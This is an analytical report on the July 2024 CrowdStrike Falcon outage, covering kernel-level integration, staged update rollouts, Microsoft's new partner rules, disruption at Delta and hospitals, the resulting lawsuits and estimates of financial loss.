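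If the July 2024 error had occurred in a user-mode version of Falcon, Windows would have closed the program and restarted it. The program would probably have read the same faulty file and failed repeatedly, but the computer would have kept running and could have received the corrected file. Until then, it would have had gaps in its protection, a far smaller problem for most organisations than a machine that does not start.

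A security program running in user mode can still hang, slow the machine down or apply a bad rule, as IlSoftware.it points out. If a new rule wrongly identified an essential part of Windows as malicious, the program might block it, and the machine might fail to start even without a memory error. Microsoft seems to have considered this, because its November announcement describes recovery mechanisms for when a security program or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. The platform lowers the risk that a failing security program will bring down Windows, but a program that can block other programs is still deeply integrated, even in user mode.

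### Recovery without a technician

Microsoft has also tried to make repair less dependent on people. Its main tool for large outages is quick machine recovery. After a computer fails to start several times, it enters the recovery environment, connects to the internet and downloads a repair from Microsoft. In July 2024, such a repair could have deleted the faulty channel file without anyone having to fix each machine by hand. Microsoft would first have needed time to prepare the repair, and each machine would still have needed a working connection.

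Microsoft planned to release this tool in late summer 2025 for Windows 11 version 24H2. It would be on by default in the Home edition, and administrators could turn it on in the Pro and Enterprise editions. Microsoft has since made it automatic on Pro machines that no organisation manages. But Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, and their machines will have the feature only if an administrator has turned it on beforehand. The tool does not cover servers, because they do not run Windows 11.

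Another tool, point-in-time restore, returns a PC to an earlier state after a bad update or a driver problem. In November 2025, Microsoft was previewing it and planned to let companies control Windows recovery through Intune, its service for managing employees' computers (Microsoft, 2025). Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026) reported the restore tool's general release in July 2026 for the Home, Pro and Enterprise editions. A third feature, which reinstalls Windows over the internet without a USB stick, began to reach users with the November 2026 update, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026).

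The same article advises readers to back up their BitLocker keys before installing that update. On some PCs, an earlier change to the certificates Windows uses to start securely had unexpectedly triggered BitLocker's recovery mode.

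## How the update reached every customer at once

Far fewer machines would have crashed on 19 July if CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of computers first and waited to see what happened. The company already released new versions of the sensor that way, but it sent content updates to all customers at once.

### Two routes to a customer's machine

CrowdStrike first runs automated tests on a new version of the sensor. It then installs the version on its own computers, a practice known as dogfooding, before releasing it to early adopters and then to all other customers. After release, according to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, customers can still choose whether to run the latest version (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2), and can set different groups of machines differently. This is a loose form of version pinning, which means staying on a fixed version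 until one decides to change. It is loose because a machine set to N-1 still updates automatically, one release behind.

Many customers seem to run a sensor version behind the latest release. Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, a guide for the college's users, lists N-1 (one version behind) as the default and N-2 (two versions behind) as the oldest version CrowdStrike recommends for customers who want to keep their breach warranty.

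Once the Content Validator had passed a new rule, CrowdStrike's cloud service sent the content update, a channel file, to every sensor that could use it. Customers did not have to approve the file, and the N-1 and N-2 settings did not apply to it. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a US House subcommittee on 24 September 2024 that the company sometimes sent 10 to 12 content updates in a day. According to his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), CrowdStrike's customers in April 2024 included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

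In The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024), Meyers explained the difference by saying that CrowdStrike had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". He said the company had since begun to do so, and that he did not believe this was standard in the industry.

Microsoft's Defender also has two update routes, but only the slower one reaches the kernel. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explains that software and driver updates, which may change kernel code, come out monthly after weeks of testing. New detection data can arrive several times a day, too often for that process, so Microsoft sends it only to parts of Defender that run in user mode, and still starts with its own machines and early-access customers. In July 2024, by contrast,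 Falcon's faster route led to a driver in the kernel.

SentinelOne, another competitor, claimed in September 2024 that it had released updates gradually for years. It had an interest in saying so two months after a rival's outage, but gradual release was not a new idea.

### Why caution did not help

A hospital might have kept its test laptops on the latest sensor version (N), its office computers one version behind (N-1) and its most important servers two versions behind (N-2). A defect in a new version would normally have appeared on the laptops weeks before that version reached the servers. But on 19 July all three groups could receive the same channel file within 78 minutes.

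The settings would have protected a machine only by keeping it on a sensor older than 7.11, because those versions lacked the template type for named pipes. But 7.11 had been available since 28 February. The Mount Holyoke guide says an N-1 sensor is usually not much more than 30 days old, which suggests that a new version came out about once a month. By July, even N-2 would have been much newer than 7.11.

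The guide also mentions a long-term track that CrowdStrike updates every June and December and supports for 12 months. If CrowdStrike offered this track in 2024, it would have protected only those customers on it who had not yet moved from the previous December's version to the June one.

CrowdStrike's preliminary review stresses that customers had "complete control" over which sensor they installed. They did, and the defective code had indeed reached them by the careful route, months earlier. What they could not control was when CrowdStrike would send that code a rule it could not handle. (Delta Air Lines later claimed that it had never consented to the update.)

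### The argument for speed

CrowdStrike had a reason to send detection data quickly, because the data is less useful when it arrives late and cannot stop an intrusion that has already happened. Meyers testified that defenders have to observe, decide and act faster than attackers, who keep shortening the time between breaking into a network and doing damage there. He also compared Falcon's customers to a population with immunity to a disease, because an attack on one of them produces information that can protect the rest.

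This is a good argument for a rule that blocks an attack already spreading from company to company, but a weaker one for the rules of 19 July, which were meant to gather data on possible new techniques. Attackers may already have been using those techniques, but the preliminary review does not describe any attack that the rules had to stop that Friday. CrowdStrike had released its previous rule of this type no later than 24 April, so it had gone almost three months without needing another.

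Even an urgent rule can go out in stages if the stages are short. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the faulty rule took effect the next time Windows sent a notice about communication between programs. Windows sends these notices often, so a pause of perhaps fifteen minutes after updating the first few hundred machines would very probably have exposed the fault.

Other faults take longer to appear. A sensor might use slightly more memory every hour, or a rule might block payroll software that a company runs only at the end of the month. No supplier could wait long enough to catch every fault and still keep up with attackers.

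### What waiting costs

Most of the evidence on delaying updates concerns patches, which repair known software flaws. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviews research and industry reports on why organisations install patches or fail to. One of its examples is WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that left at least 45 hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service unable to use their computer systems. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that basic measures such as patching could have prevented the attack or reduced its effects. The credit agency Equifax also failed to install a patch in 2017. The resulting breach affected 147 million consumers and led to a $700 million settlement.

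Both organisations had failed to apply a patch at all. The official deadlines that Nurse cites are also much longer than a short first stage would take. Australia's cyber security agency recommends patching internet-facing systems within two weeks, or within 48 hours if a method of attack already exists. When a serious flaw was found in Log4j, a widely used logging program, CISA gave US federal agencies six days. A supplier could test an update on a small group for an hour, or even overnight, without using much of that time.

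Another of Nurse's figures is more favourable to CrowdStrike. Attackers exploit a quarter of high-risk flaws on the day the flaws become public. Customers can hardly install a patch that fast, so new detection data may be their best protection in those first hours. Still, the figure measures only how quickly attackers move. To set the length of a rollout stage, one would need to know how many attacks succeed because a detection rule arrived two hours late.

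Releasing updates too fast can make customers slower to install later ones. Nurse lists bad patches among the reasons organisations put off updates, citing the CrowdStrike outage as a recent example. Administrators who spent that July weekend deleting channel files may well delay the next urgent update.

The pressure to release updates quickly has grown since the outage. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* reports that Microsoft uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to look for flaws in Windows. Attackers have similar tools, and Microsoft expects each security release to contain more fixes than before. Microsoft can reverse a single bad change without removing the rest of an update.

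Microsoft is also moving part of Defender off the monthly Windows update schedule so that it can deliver improvements sooner, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). It began with Windows 10 machines in late May 2026 and planned to finish by the autumn.

### The arithmetic of a first stage

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes and crashed 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 a minute. The rate was probably uneven, because sensors already online could fetch the file immediately while others had to connect first. At the average rate, more than a million machines would have crashed even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file after only ten minutes.

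If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one percent of machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have gone down, 99 percent fewer than actually did. This assumes that the first group was typical of the machines that did crash, and that CrowdStrike noticed the crashes before starting the second stage. If it had sent the file to another 10 percent before noticing, the total would have been about 935,000.

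A crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed, so CrowdStrike would have had to look for machines that had stopped connecting. The loss of the whole first group might have looked like normal weekly variation in the total count of connected machines. Within the group, almost every machine would have gone offline in minutes.

A smaller group would have been enough to catch this fault. It crashed machines so reliably that a test on a hundred of CrowdStrike's own Windows computers would have revealed it, possibly before any customer received the file. Rare faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a test on 100 machines has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a crash. A group of 85,000 would produce eight or nine crashes, which a supplier might or might not connect with the update.

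Microsoft's guide advises organisations to update their less valuable machines first. But an early group made up entirely of spare laptops could miss a fault that affects only servers, so it also has to include some important machines or close copies of them.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike concluded in its root cause analysis that every new rule should go out in stages, and by 6 August 2024 it had changed its system to do this. A new rule goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step CrowdStrike waits and checks for crashes, slow machines and sudden jumps in false alarms, and it withdraws the rule if it finds a problem.

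The stages do not seem to have made CrowdStrike send fewer updates. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that the company was still releasing 10 to 12 a day in September.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes another new distribution system, which automatically moves content from ring to ring based on what the company calls "golden signals", presumably measures such as the crash rate. The sensor can also now detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to safe mode without a technician.

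Customers also have more control. They can set separate schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, follow each release on a dashboard, and pin content to a particular version. According to CrowdStrike's technical documentation, *content_update_policy*, a customer can take content early, take it at general release or, for most types, pause it. Those who wait for general release can add a delay of one to 72 hours. Customers can delay the type of content CrowdStrike calls system-critical, but they cannot pause it.

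The documentation does not link these types to numbered channel files, so it is unclear which setting would cover file 291. One type is named "rapid_response", but its description refers to lists of allowed and blocked items, which may not be the same as Rapid Response Content.

On 19 July, a machine with a one-hour delay could have received the faulty file only during the 18 minutes between 05:09 and the file's withdrawal at 05:27. A machine with a two-hour delay would not have received it at all.

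Delaying an update protects a customer only if someone else installs it first. If every customer had chosen a two-hour delay and CrowdStrike had not tried the file on its own machines, the crashes would have begun everywhere at 06:09. Each customer has a reason to let others take the risk, so CrowdStrike needs its own test machines and enough customers willing to install updates early in return for getting new protection sooner.

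A pinned machine avoids faulty new content but also misses good new content, so its protection against recent attacks gets steadily worse.

### Microsoft's rules for other companies

CrowdStrike's changes covered only its own product. Microsoft could ask the whole industry to make the same changes through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make security software for Windows.

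In September 2024, Microsoft and security companies met to discuss how to release updates in stages to very different kinds of machine, and how to pause or reverse a release. The meeting was not meant to take decisions, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). In November, Microsoft announced that "all security product updates must be gradual", and version 3.0 of its programme for these companies made this a condition of membership. Members have to release updates in rings (to one group of machines after another), monitor the effects of each update, and test their plans for handling an incident.

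About a year after the outage, David Weston, who led Windows security at Microsoft, explained the rules for partners in an interview for CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*. He said that a company that does not comply cannot be a partner and loses access to the systems that partners use.

Weston called safe release "the most important thing you can do", whether a product runs in user mode or in the kernel, because a bad update can disable a machine from either. Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a mistake to a small share of machines, whatever the cause. It doesn't protect the machines that receive the faulty update, but moving code out of the kernel helps them.

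### Have the new rules worked?

There is some evidence that companies follow the rules, but it comes from the companies themselves and from Microsoft. In Microsoft's June 2025 announcement, CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said his company had met all the new standards. Weston said dozens of companies had done so and others, which he did not name, were still working on it, some because they had to change their code.

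Outsiders have little means of checking. Members of the programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, and as late as March 2026 Geller found that Microsoft and its partners had said little in public about the wider redesign. Microsoft's published membership criteria require a yearly test by an independent laboratory, but those tests mainly measure how well a product protects against malicious software. They would not show whether its maker had sent new detection rules to every customer at once.

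There is even less evidence that the stages have caught a fault. CrowdStrike's anniversary article describes the new system at length but mentions no bad update that it stopped, and Weston gave no example either. The stages may have caught faults that went unreported, since a fault that stops at the first ring affects few people and a security company has little reason to publicise it.

A period without another such failure would not prove much either. According to Meyers, CrowdStrike had worked for a decade without an incident like this one. If such a failure happens about once in ten years, the chance of avoiding one in any two years is roughly 80 percent, even if nothing has changed. The number of updates CrowdStrike has pulled back from an early ring would be far better evidence, and the company presumably knows that number.

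## How crashed computers grounded flights and disrupted hospitals

The harm a crashed computer did on 19 July depended on what people needed it for. A crashed laptop might interrupt one office worker's work for a morning, while a crashed server that an airline used to assign pilots could strand thousands of passengers, some of whom would still be waiting after technicians had repaired it. Airlines and hospitals are the best documented of the affected sectors.

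### What a flight needs from computers

An airline needs computers at almost every step between selling a ticket and closing the aircraft door. At check-in, an agent uses a computer to look up the booking, check the passenger's documents and print a boarding pass and bag tag. The check-in system also counts the passengers and bags on each flight. The airline uses those counts to calculate the aircraft's weight and balance, which pilots must know before take-off.

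Staff can do part of this work by hand, and on 19 July some passengers in India travelled on handwritten boarding passes. Assigning crews by hand is much harder. Each flight needs pilots qualified for that type of aircraft and enough flight attendants for its seats. Safety rules limit how long crews can work and set a minimum rest between shifts. The airline therefore has to know where thousands of crew members are, when each of them started work and which aircraft each pilot can fly. It also has to track its aircraft, because most make several flights a day and each flight begins where the last one ended.

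One cancellation can therefore lead to several more. Suppose an aircraft is due to fly from Atlanta to Boston in the morning. Two pilots waiting in Boston will fly it back to Atlanta, then take another aircraft to Denver. If the airline cancels the morning flight because its check-in computers have crashed, the pilots have no aircraft to fly back, and the Denver aircraft is left in Atlanta without its pilots. By the time another aircraft reaches them, they may be too close to the limit on their working hours to go on to Denver. In that case, the airline loses three flights, although the check-in computers may have been working again for hours.

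Rebooking the passengers also takes time, because airlines fill most of their seats in July. If a 200-seat aircraft is usually 85 percent full, a cancelled flight leaves 170 people to rebook. Each later flight on the route has only 30 empty seats, so the airline needs six flights to carry them all.

An airline's schedule can collapse without any computer crashing. In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted Southwest Airlines, and its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the changes. The airline cancelled almost 17,000 flights, many of them after the weather had improved and its competitors had recovered.

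### Delta and its competitors

Most airlines had their computers running again within hours and their flights back to normal within a few days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. United Airlines, which is similar in size, cancelled about 1,500.

Delta says the cancellations affected 1.4 million passengers. It puts the cost at $550 million, made up of about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. It saved about $50 million on fuel for the flights it didn't operate, which leaves a net loss of $500 million, or roughly $360 per passenger. No court has tested Delta's figures yet.

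Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, about 5,500 more than United. The comparison is rough because the airlines have different routes and probably had different numbers of crashed machines. But both received the same faulty file on the same night, so most of Delta's cancellations must have been related to its own systems or how it handled the recovery.

Delta reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. The article also reports 5,000 cancelled flights, which may be an earlier count. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that his company relied more heavily than its competitors on Microsoft and CrowdStrike together.

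Restarting the servers did not restore Delta's schedule, so the number of servers does not fully explain the delay. On 21 July, Bastian told customers that a Delta crew-tracking tool had been unable to process the number of changes caused by the shutdown. The next day, the airline said this system was taking the most time and manual work to bring up to date. Staff had to find out where crew members were before the software could assign them sensibly. Meanwhile, Delta was cancelling more flights, which presumably made some of the new information out of date too.

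### Two explanations for the delay

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights* reports Delta's main claim, that CrowdStrike failed to test the update before releasing it worldwide. Delta also accused the company of having "cut corners" for profit.

Aviation News Online's *Delta can pursue lawsuit against CrowdStrike over IT outage* mentions a letter in which CrowdStrike's lawyers rejected Delta's demands before the suit. CrowdStrike blamed the slow recovery on Delta's old computer systems and said Delta had not accepted its offer of on-site help. Microsoft's lawyers made similar points in a separate letter, writing that Delta had turned down free help on each of the first few days and had apparently not modernised its systems as its competitors had. They also said that the crew-tracking system, which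 had caused much of the trouble, did not run on Windows.

Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology since 2016. It also said that CrowdStrike's chief executive had made his personal offer of help only on the evening of Monday 22 July, when most of Delta's critical systems were already working.

All the companies had money at stake when they wrote these letters. Delta has the better argument on testing, because CrowdStrike had not run the new rules on a test machine. But United and the other airlines received the same untested rules, so the lack of testing can't explain why Delta took so much longer to recover.

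CrowdStrike and Microsoft have the stronger case on the delay, although "old systems" is a vague explanation. If Microsoft is right that the crew-tracking system did not run on Windows, the faulty file cannot have crashed it directly. The system may have lost its connection to Windows machines that supplied it with information, then received more corrections than it could handle when those machines came back online. That would also fit Bastian's description. A more modern system might have coped better, but it would not have faced such a disruption if the Windows machines had kept running.

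It is also unclear how much the refused help would have achieved. Extra people could have sped up the manual repairs, but they would have been less useful for locating pilots.

### The case in Georgia

CrowdStrike asked the Superior Court of Fulton County, Georgia, which is hearing Delta's lawsuit, to dismiss it. When deciding such a request, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether the law would then provide a remedy. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass but dismissed some of its other claims.

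News reports differed on which company the ruling favored. According to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed most of it, including claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. Which claims survived probably matters more than how many, because the contract between the two companies limits damages.

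CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told Transportation Today that the contract would cap any remaining liability "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $10 million would be only 2 percent of Delta's claimed loss. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* also quotes him as confident that the final liability will be negligible. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Security Management before the ruling that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer may win in court and still recover very little. He thought Delta's negligence claim had almost no chance, but that evidence at trial could change this.

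Courts in Georgia do not usually let a contract excuse gross negligence, so that claim may be Delta's best way around the cap. But it is hard to prove, because Georgia law defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Delta argues that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and the technical evidence supports this. CrowdStrike can answer that it tested the template type during development, ran a stress test in March and checked the July rules with its validator. A jury might therefore think CrowdStrike was careless but not find it grossly negligent.

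Delta's trespass claim rests on a Georgia law that forbids using someone else's computer without authority in order to interfere with it. Delta says it never agreed to the 19 July update, and it can point out that its version settings gave it no control over content updates. But Delta installed Falcon knowing that CrowdStrike would send it new detection data, and CrowdStrike clearly did not mean to crash Delta's computers. If the claim succeeds anyway, other companies that update their customers' software automatically may have to ask for clearer permission.

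CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. In its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the Georgia case was still in discovery, the stage when the two sides must exchange evidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the litigation as pending in June 2026, and no news of a trial or settlement had appeared by the autumn.

### The government inquiry and the other lawsuits

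The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into Delta within days of the outage, after receiving what it called a "high volume" of complaints. It closed the inquiry in 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that June. The department found that Delta had promptly refunded passengers, adequately helped them with their bags and appropriately assisted those with disabilities. It also linked the closure to a presidential instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest. The department told Delta to provide adequate customer service, including promptly notifying passengers of their right to seek a refund.

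Delta welcomed the decision to close the inquiry as recognition of the "catastrophic circumstances" it had faced. But the inquiry examined how the airline treated its passengers, so its closure does not settle whether Delta or CrowdStrike was responsible for the slow recovery.

Passengers have sued both Delta and CrowdStrike. In January 2026 a federal judge let Delta's customers pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). A federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' case against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because of the Airline Deregulation Act, a US law that blocks state-law claims related to airline services. Congress wanted to keep airlines from facing different rules in every state. According to CrowdStrike, the court held that the law applied even though the company is not an airline.

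An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. In September one of the passengers asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that lower courts increasingly disagree about how far the Act reaches (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). If the dismissal stands, stranded passengers will find it very hard to recover anything from CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, claiming that the company had misled them about its software testing. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case. ITPro reports that he found most of the disputed statements neither false nor misleading in context. He had concerns about some statements on federal security requirements, but said the shareholders had not shown an intent to defraud. In March and April 2026, courts dismissed three more groups of shareholder suits, against CrowdStrike's directors and officers.

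CrowdStrike was still spending money on the outage almost two years later, recording $18.1 million in legal and other related expenses for the three months to 30 April 2026, after deducting expected insurance payments. It had also offered settlements to some customers, but said the total was immaterial and would be covered by its insurance.

An insurer is also refusing to pay United for its losses. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* describes a federal case in Illinois in which the insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full. The insurer has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, some of the cost of the outage has moved from the airline to other companies.

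### Working on paper at Mass General Brigham

When their computers fail, airlines can cancel flights and hospitals can postpone planned operations, but hospitals still have to treat emergency patients and those already on their wards.

Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, had 45,000 computers crash. On 19 July it cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments, kept its emergency departments open and switched to paper records. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes in detail the difficulties this caused. Paul Biddinger, who leads the health system's emergency planning, guessed that perhaps half the staff had never really worked on paper.

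When a doctor orders a drug, the electronic record prompts for each detail, such as the dose. Mass General Brigham's old paper form had only a blank space, so doctors had to remember what to include. The hospital system has since added boxes to the form for the drug, dose, concentration, time and any conditions under which a nurse should withhold the drug.

Hospitals also struggled to deliver test results. Laboratory staff normally enter results in the electronic record, where doctors can read them. Without the record, they had to telephone each doctor, and a large hospital carries out thousands of tests a day. At two minutes a call, 3,000 results would take 100 hours of staff time. Biddinger said phone calls could not keep up. His hospitals have been working on ways to get results onto paper quickly, which usually means having runners carry them around the building.

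The work did not end when the computers restarted, because staff then had to bring the electronic records up to date.

Mass General Brigham now also trains staff to use a backup computer in each clinical area. These computers regularly save important records and treatment instructions to their own disks, so staff can still read some of them if the network fails. But a faulty update like the one of 19 July could crash these computers too if they ran the same software, so the health system has also tightened its testing and scheduling of computer changes.

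### What internet scans found at 2,232 hospitals

The best evidence of how widespread the disruption was across hospitals comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning hospital networks from the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they had measurements from before, during and after the outage. They used those from 5 July to 3 August 2024.

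The study covered US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic record system. Every three hours, a program tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. The researchers recorded a disruption if the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies). Every two and a half hours, a second program checked the connections through which hospitals share health records with outside applications.

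The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0 percent, immediately after the update. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the record connections alone identified 206, and both methods identified the remaining 93.

The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services, and four members of the team examined each one by visiting web pages and reading their code. They classified 239 (21.8 percent) as patient-facing. These included systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and transferring patients' documents between hospitals, and portals where staff read health records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research.

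The largest category contained 631 services that were either irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. The irrelevant ones included donation pages and test versions of software not yet in use. The researchers could not identify others because they were behind security restrictions or had since gone offline. Some of these may also have been patient-facing, so the count of 239 patient-facing services may be too low.

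Most of the disruption was short. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans identified, 321 (58.1 percent) recovered within six hours, and 43 (7.8 percent) were down for more than 48 hours. The study describes these as services, but the percentages fit the 553 hospitals, not the 1,098 services. The record connections, which belonged to 52 healthcare organisations running 299 hospitals, had a similarly short median downtime of 5.1 hours.

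### CrowdStrike's objection

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It complained that the researchers had not checked their findings with the hospitals or established that the disrupted networks used Windows or Falcon. It also pointed out that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a separate outage around the same time, which might have caused some of the disruption.

The complaint about checking is fair, and Tully and colleagues acknowledge part of it. They write that a failed connection strongly suggests trouble with a hospital's record system, but they cannot rule out that the system was still working inside the building unless hospital staff confirm otherwise.

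The Azure outage probably explains only a small part of the result. Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. According to its report *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), about 300 of the more than 6,000 technology companies it monitors report an interruption on a normal working day. The number rose to 419 on 18 July, which Parametrix attributes to Azure, and to 700 on 19 July. The comparison is indirect because these companies are not hospitals.

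The evidence from the two kinds of scan is also not equally strong. The record connections typically had 6 failures a day before the outage, 128 on 19 July, and an average of 10.5 a day afterwards. A jump that large on that particular day is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The address scans are harder to judge because the paper gives no comparable figure for a normal day. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of scans would fall at least two standard deviations below average by chance, and the researchers scanned each hospital eight times a day. Real counts may well be steadier. But the address scans are the only evidence for 460 of the 759 hospitals, so the total is less certain than the 299 that the record connections support.

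The scans may also have missed many failures. They could detect only equipment that responds to contact from the public internet, and most computers on a hospital ward sit behind a firewall that blocks such contact. A hospital could have lost thousands of these computers while its public addresses continued to respond. Tully and colleagues note that services in the cloud or behind firewalls were harder to measure. The study also did not cover hospitals without Epic.

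The study also did not measure injuries. The researchers inferred from what the services do that 239 of the disrupted ones may have affected patient safety. They cite evidence that unplanned computer failures are associated with more medical errors, but say that good data on what happens to patients is lacking. A portal that was down for five hours may have delayed an urgent diagnosis, or nobody may have needed it that morning. It is unknown whether the outage injured or killed any patients in these hospitals.

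### Where the figure of $5.4 billion comes from

Parametrix produced the most widely quoted estimate of the financial damage, $5.4 billion. It covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, which Parametrix excluded because of its central role in the outage. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported the figure on 24 July, less than a week after the update and before Delta had published its own losses.

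To make the estimate, Parametrix first identified which of the 499 companies had suffered disruption, and counted 124, about a quarter. It then used a financial model to estimate each industry's losses. Parametrix says in its report that it draws on more than 54 billion data points about the past performance of cloud services, but it does not give the model's formula or assumptions. Outsiders therefore cannot use the report to repeat the calculation or judge how far off it might be.

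Health companies had the largest estimated loss, $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion and airlines with $0.86 billion, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B*. Together, these three industries account for almost three quarters of the total. The health figure is a poor guide to losses at hospitals in general because it covers Fortune 500 companies, which include health insurers and drug distributors but not non-profit hospital systems such as Mass General Brigham.

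Software companies were less affected. Only 21 percent had outages, Axios reports, because most of them run their services on Linux. This probably reduced losses elsewhere, since many businesses depend on those services.

The $500 million net loss that Delta later claimed would be 58 percent of Parametrix's estimate for all the Fortune 500 airlines combined. This is possible, given how many more flights Delta cancelled than United. But Parametrix counted every airline on the list as affected, including Southwest, which said its flights were operating normally. The estimate seems to have the right order of magnitude for airlines, though one company's unproven claim is a weak test.

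Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because large companies' policies have low limits and leave them to bear much of a loss themselves. Fortune (2024) reports similar ranges from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which estimated insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analysis firm CyberCube, which estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter's estimate appears to cover insured companies worldwide, while Parametrix's covers only the Fortune 500, so their similarity is weaker support for either estimate than it seems.

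The total loss was almost certainly higher than the $5.4 billion estimate, which leaves out smaller companies, public bodies, most businesses outside the United States and the losses of companies whose suppliers went down. It also omits what the outage cost individuals, such as a passenger who paid for a hotel or a patient who took a day off work for a cancelled operation.

The $5.4 billion in losses covers only 124 large companies, while the 8.5 million crashed machines belonged to organisations all over the world, so dividing one figure by the other does not give a meaningful average. The result, about $635 per machine, is too low for the 124 companies because it includes other organisations' machines, and too low worldwide because it leaves out those organisations' losses.

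Even a correct average loss per machine would be a poor estimate for any particular machine. Delta's claimed loss comes to about $12,500 for each of the 40,000 servers it reset, and most of that was the cost of cancelled flights.

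## How much of the damage integration depth explains

One way to break down the damage is to treat it as a product of four numbers:

loss = machines reached × chance that a reached machine fails × loss per failed machine per hour × hours to recovery

A machine counts as reached when it receives the faulty update, and as failed when it can no longer do its job. The hours of disruption continue until the work that depends on the machine is back to normal, which at Delta took longer than restarting the servers.

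Integration depth raises the last three factors. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the defect was far more likely to crash the whole machine, and because Falcon loads early in startup, recovery took hours longer. The loss per hour depends on a different kind of depth, which is how heavily an organisation's work relies on its computers. A clinic that can continue on paper loses less per hour than one that cannot.

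Deeper integration does not increase the number of machines a defect reaches. That number depends on how many machines run the software, how many are switched on and how the supplier releases updates. A photo editor can update itself on millions of computers in an afternoon without being able to halt any of them. A supplier can change how it delivers updates without changing how deeply its software is integrated, although automatic delivery may seem like part of depth because nobody at the customer can step in. CrowdStrike, for example, began releasing content in stages within weeks of the outage but kept its driver in the kernel.

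### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose 8.5 million machines receive an update and all fail. Each failed machine is out of use for 25 hours and costs its owner $40 an hour, so the loss is $1,000 per machine and $8.5 billion in total. The number of machines comes from evidence, but the other figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, so the ratios between the results matter more than the results themselves.

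| Change | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | $8.5 billion |
| The security program crashes in user mode and restarts itself | 1 machine in 100 still stops working | $85 million |
| The supplier starts with 1 percent of machines | It notices the fault before the second stage | $85 million |
| Two equally large vendors share the market | Only one of them releases a faulty update | $4.25 billion |
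| Technicians can repair machines remotely | Recovery takes 2 hours instead of 25 | $680 million |

The user-mode figure leaves out the cost of any attack that succeeds while the security program is down. The figure for remote repair assumes that somebody can write and test a repair within two hours and that crashed machines can still reach the network.

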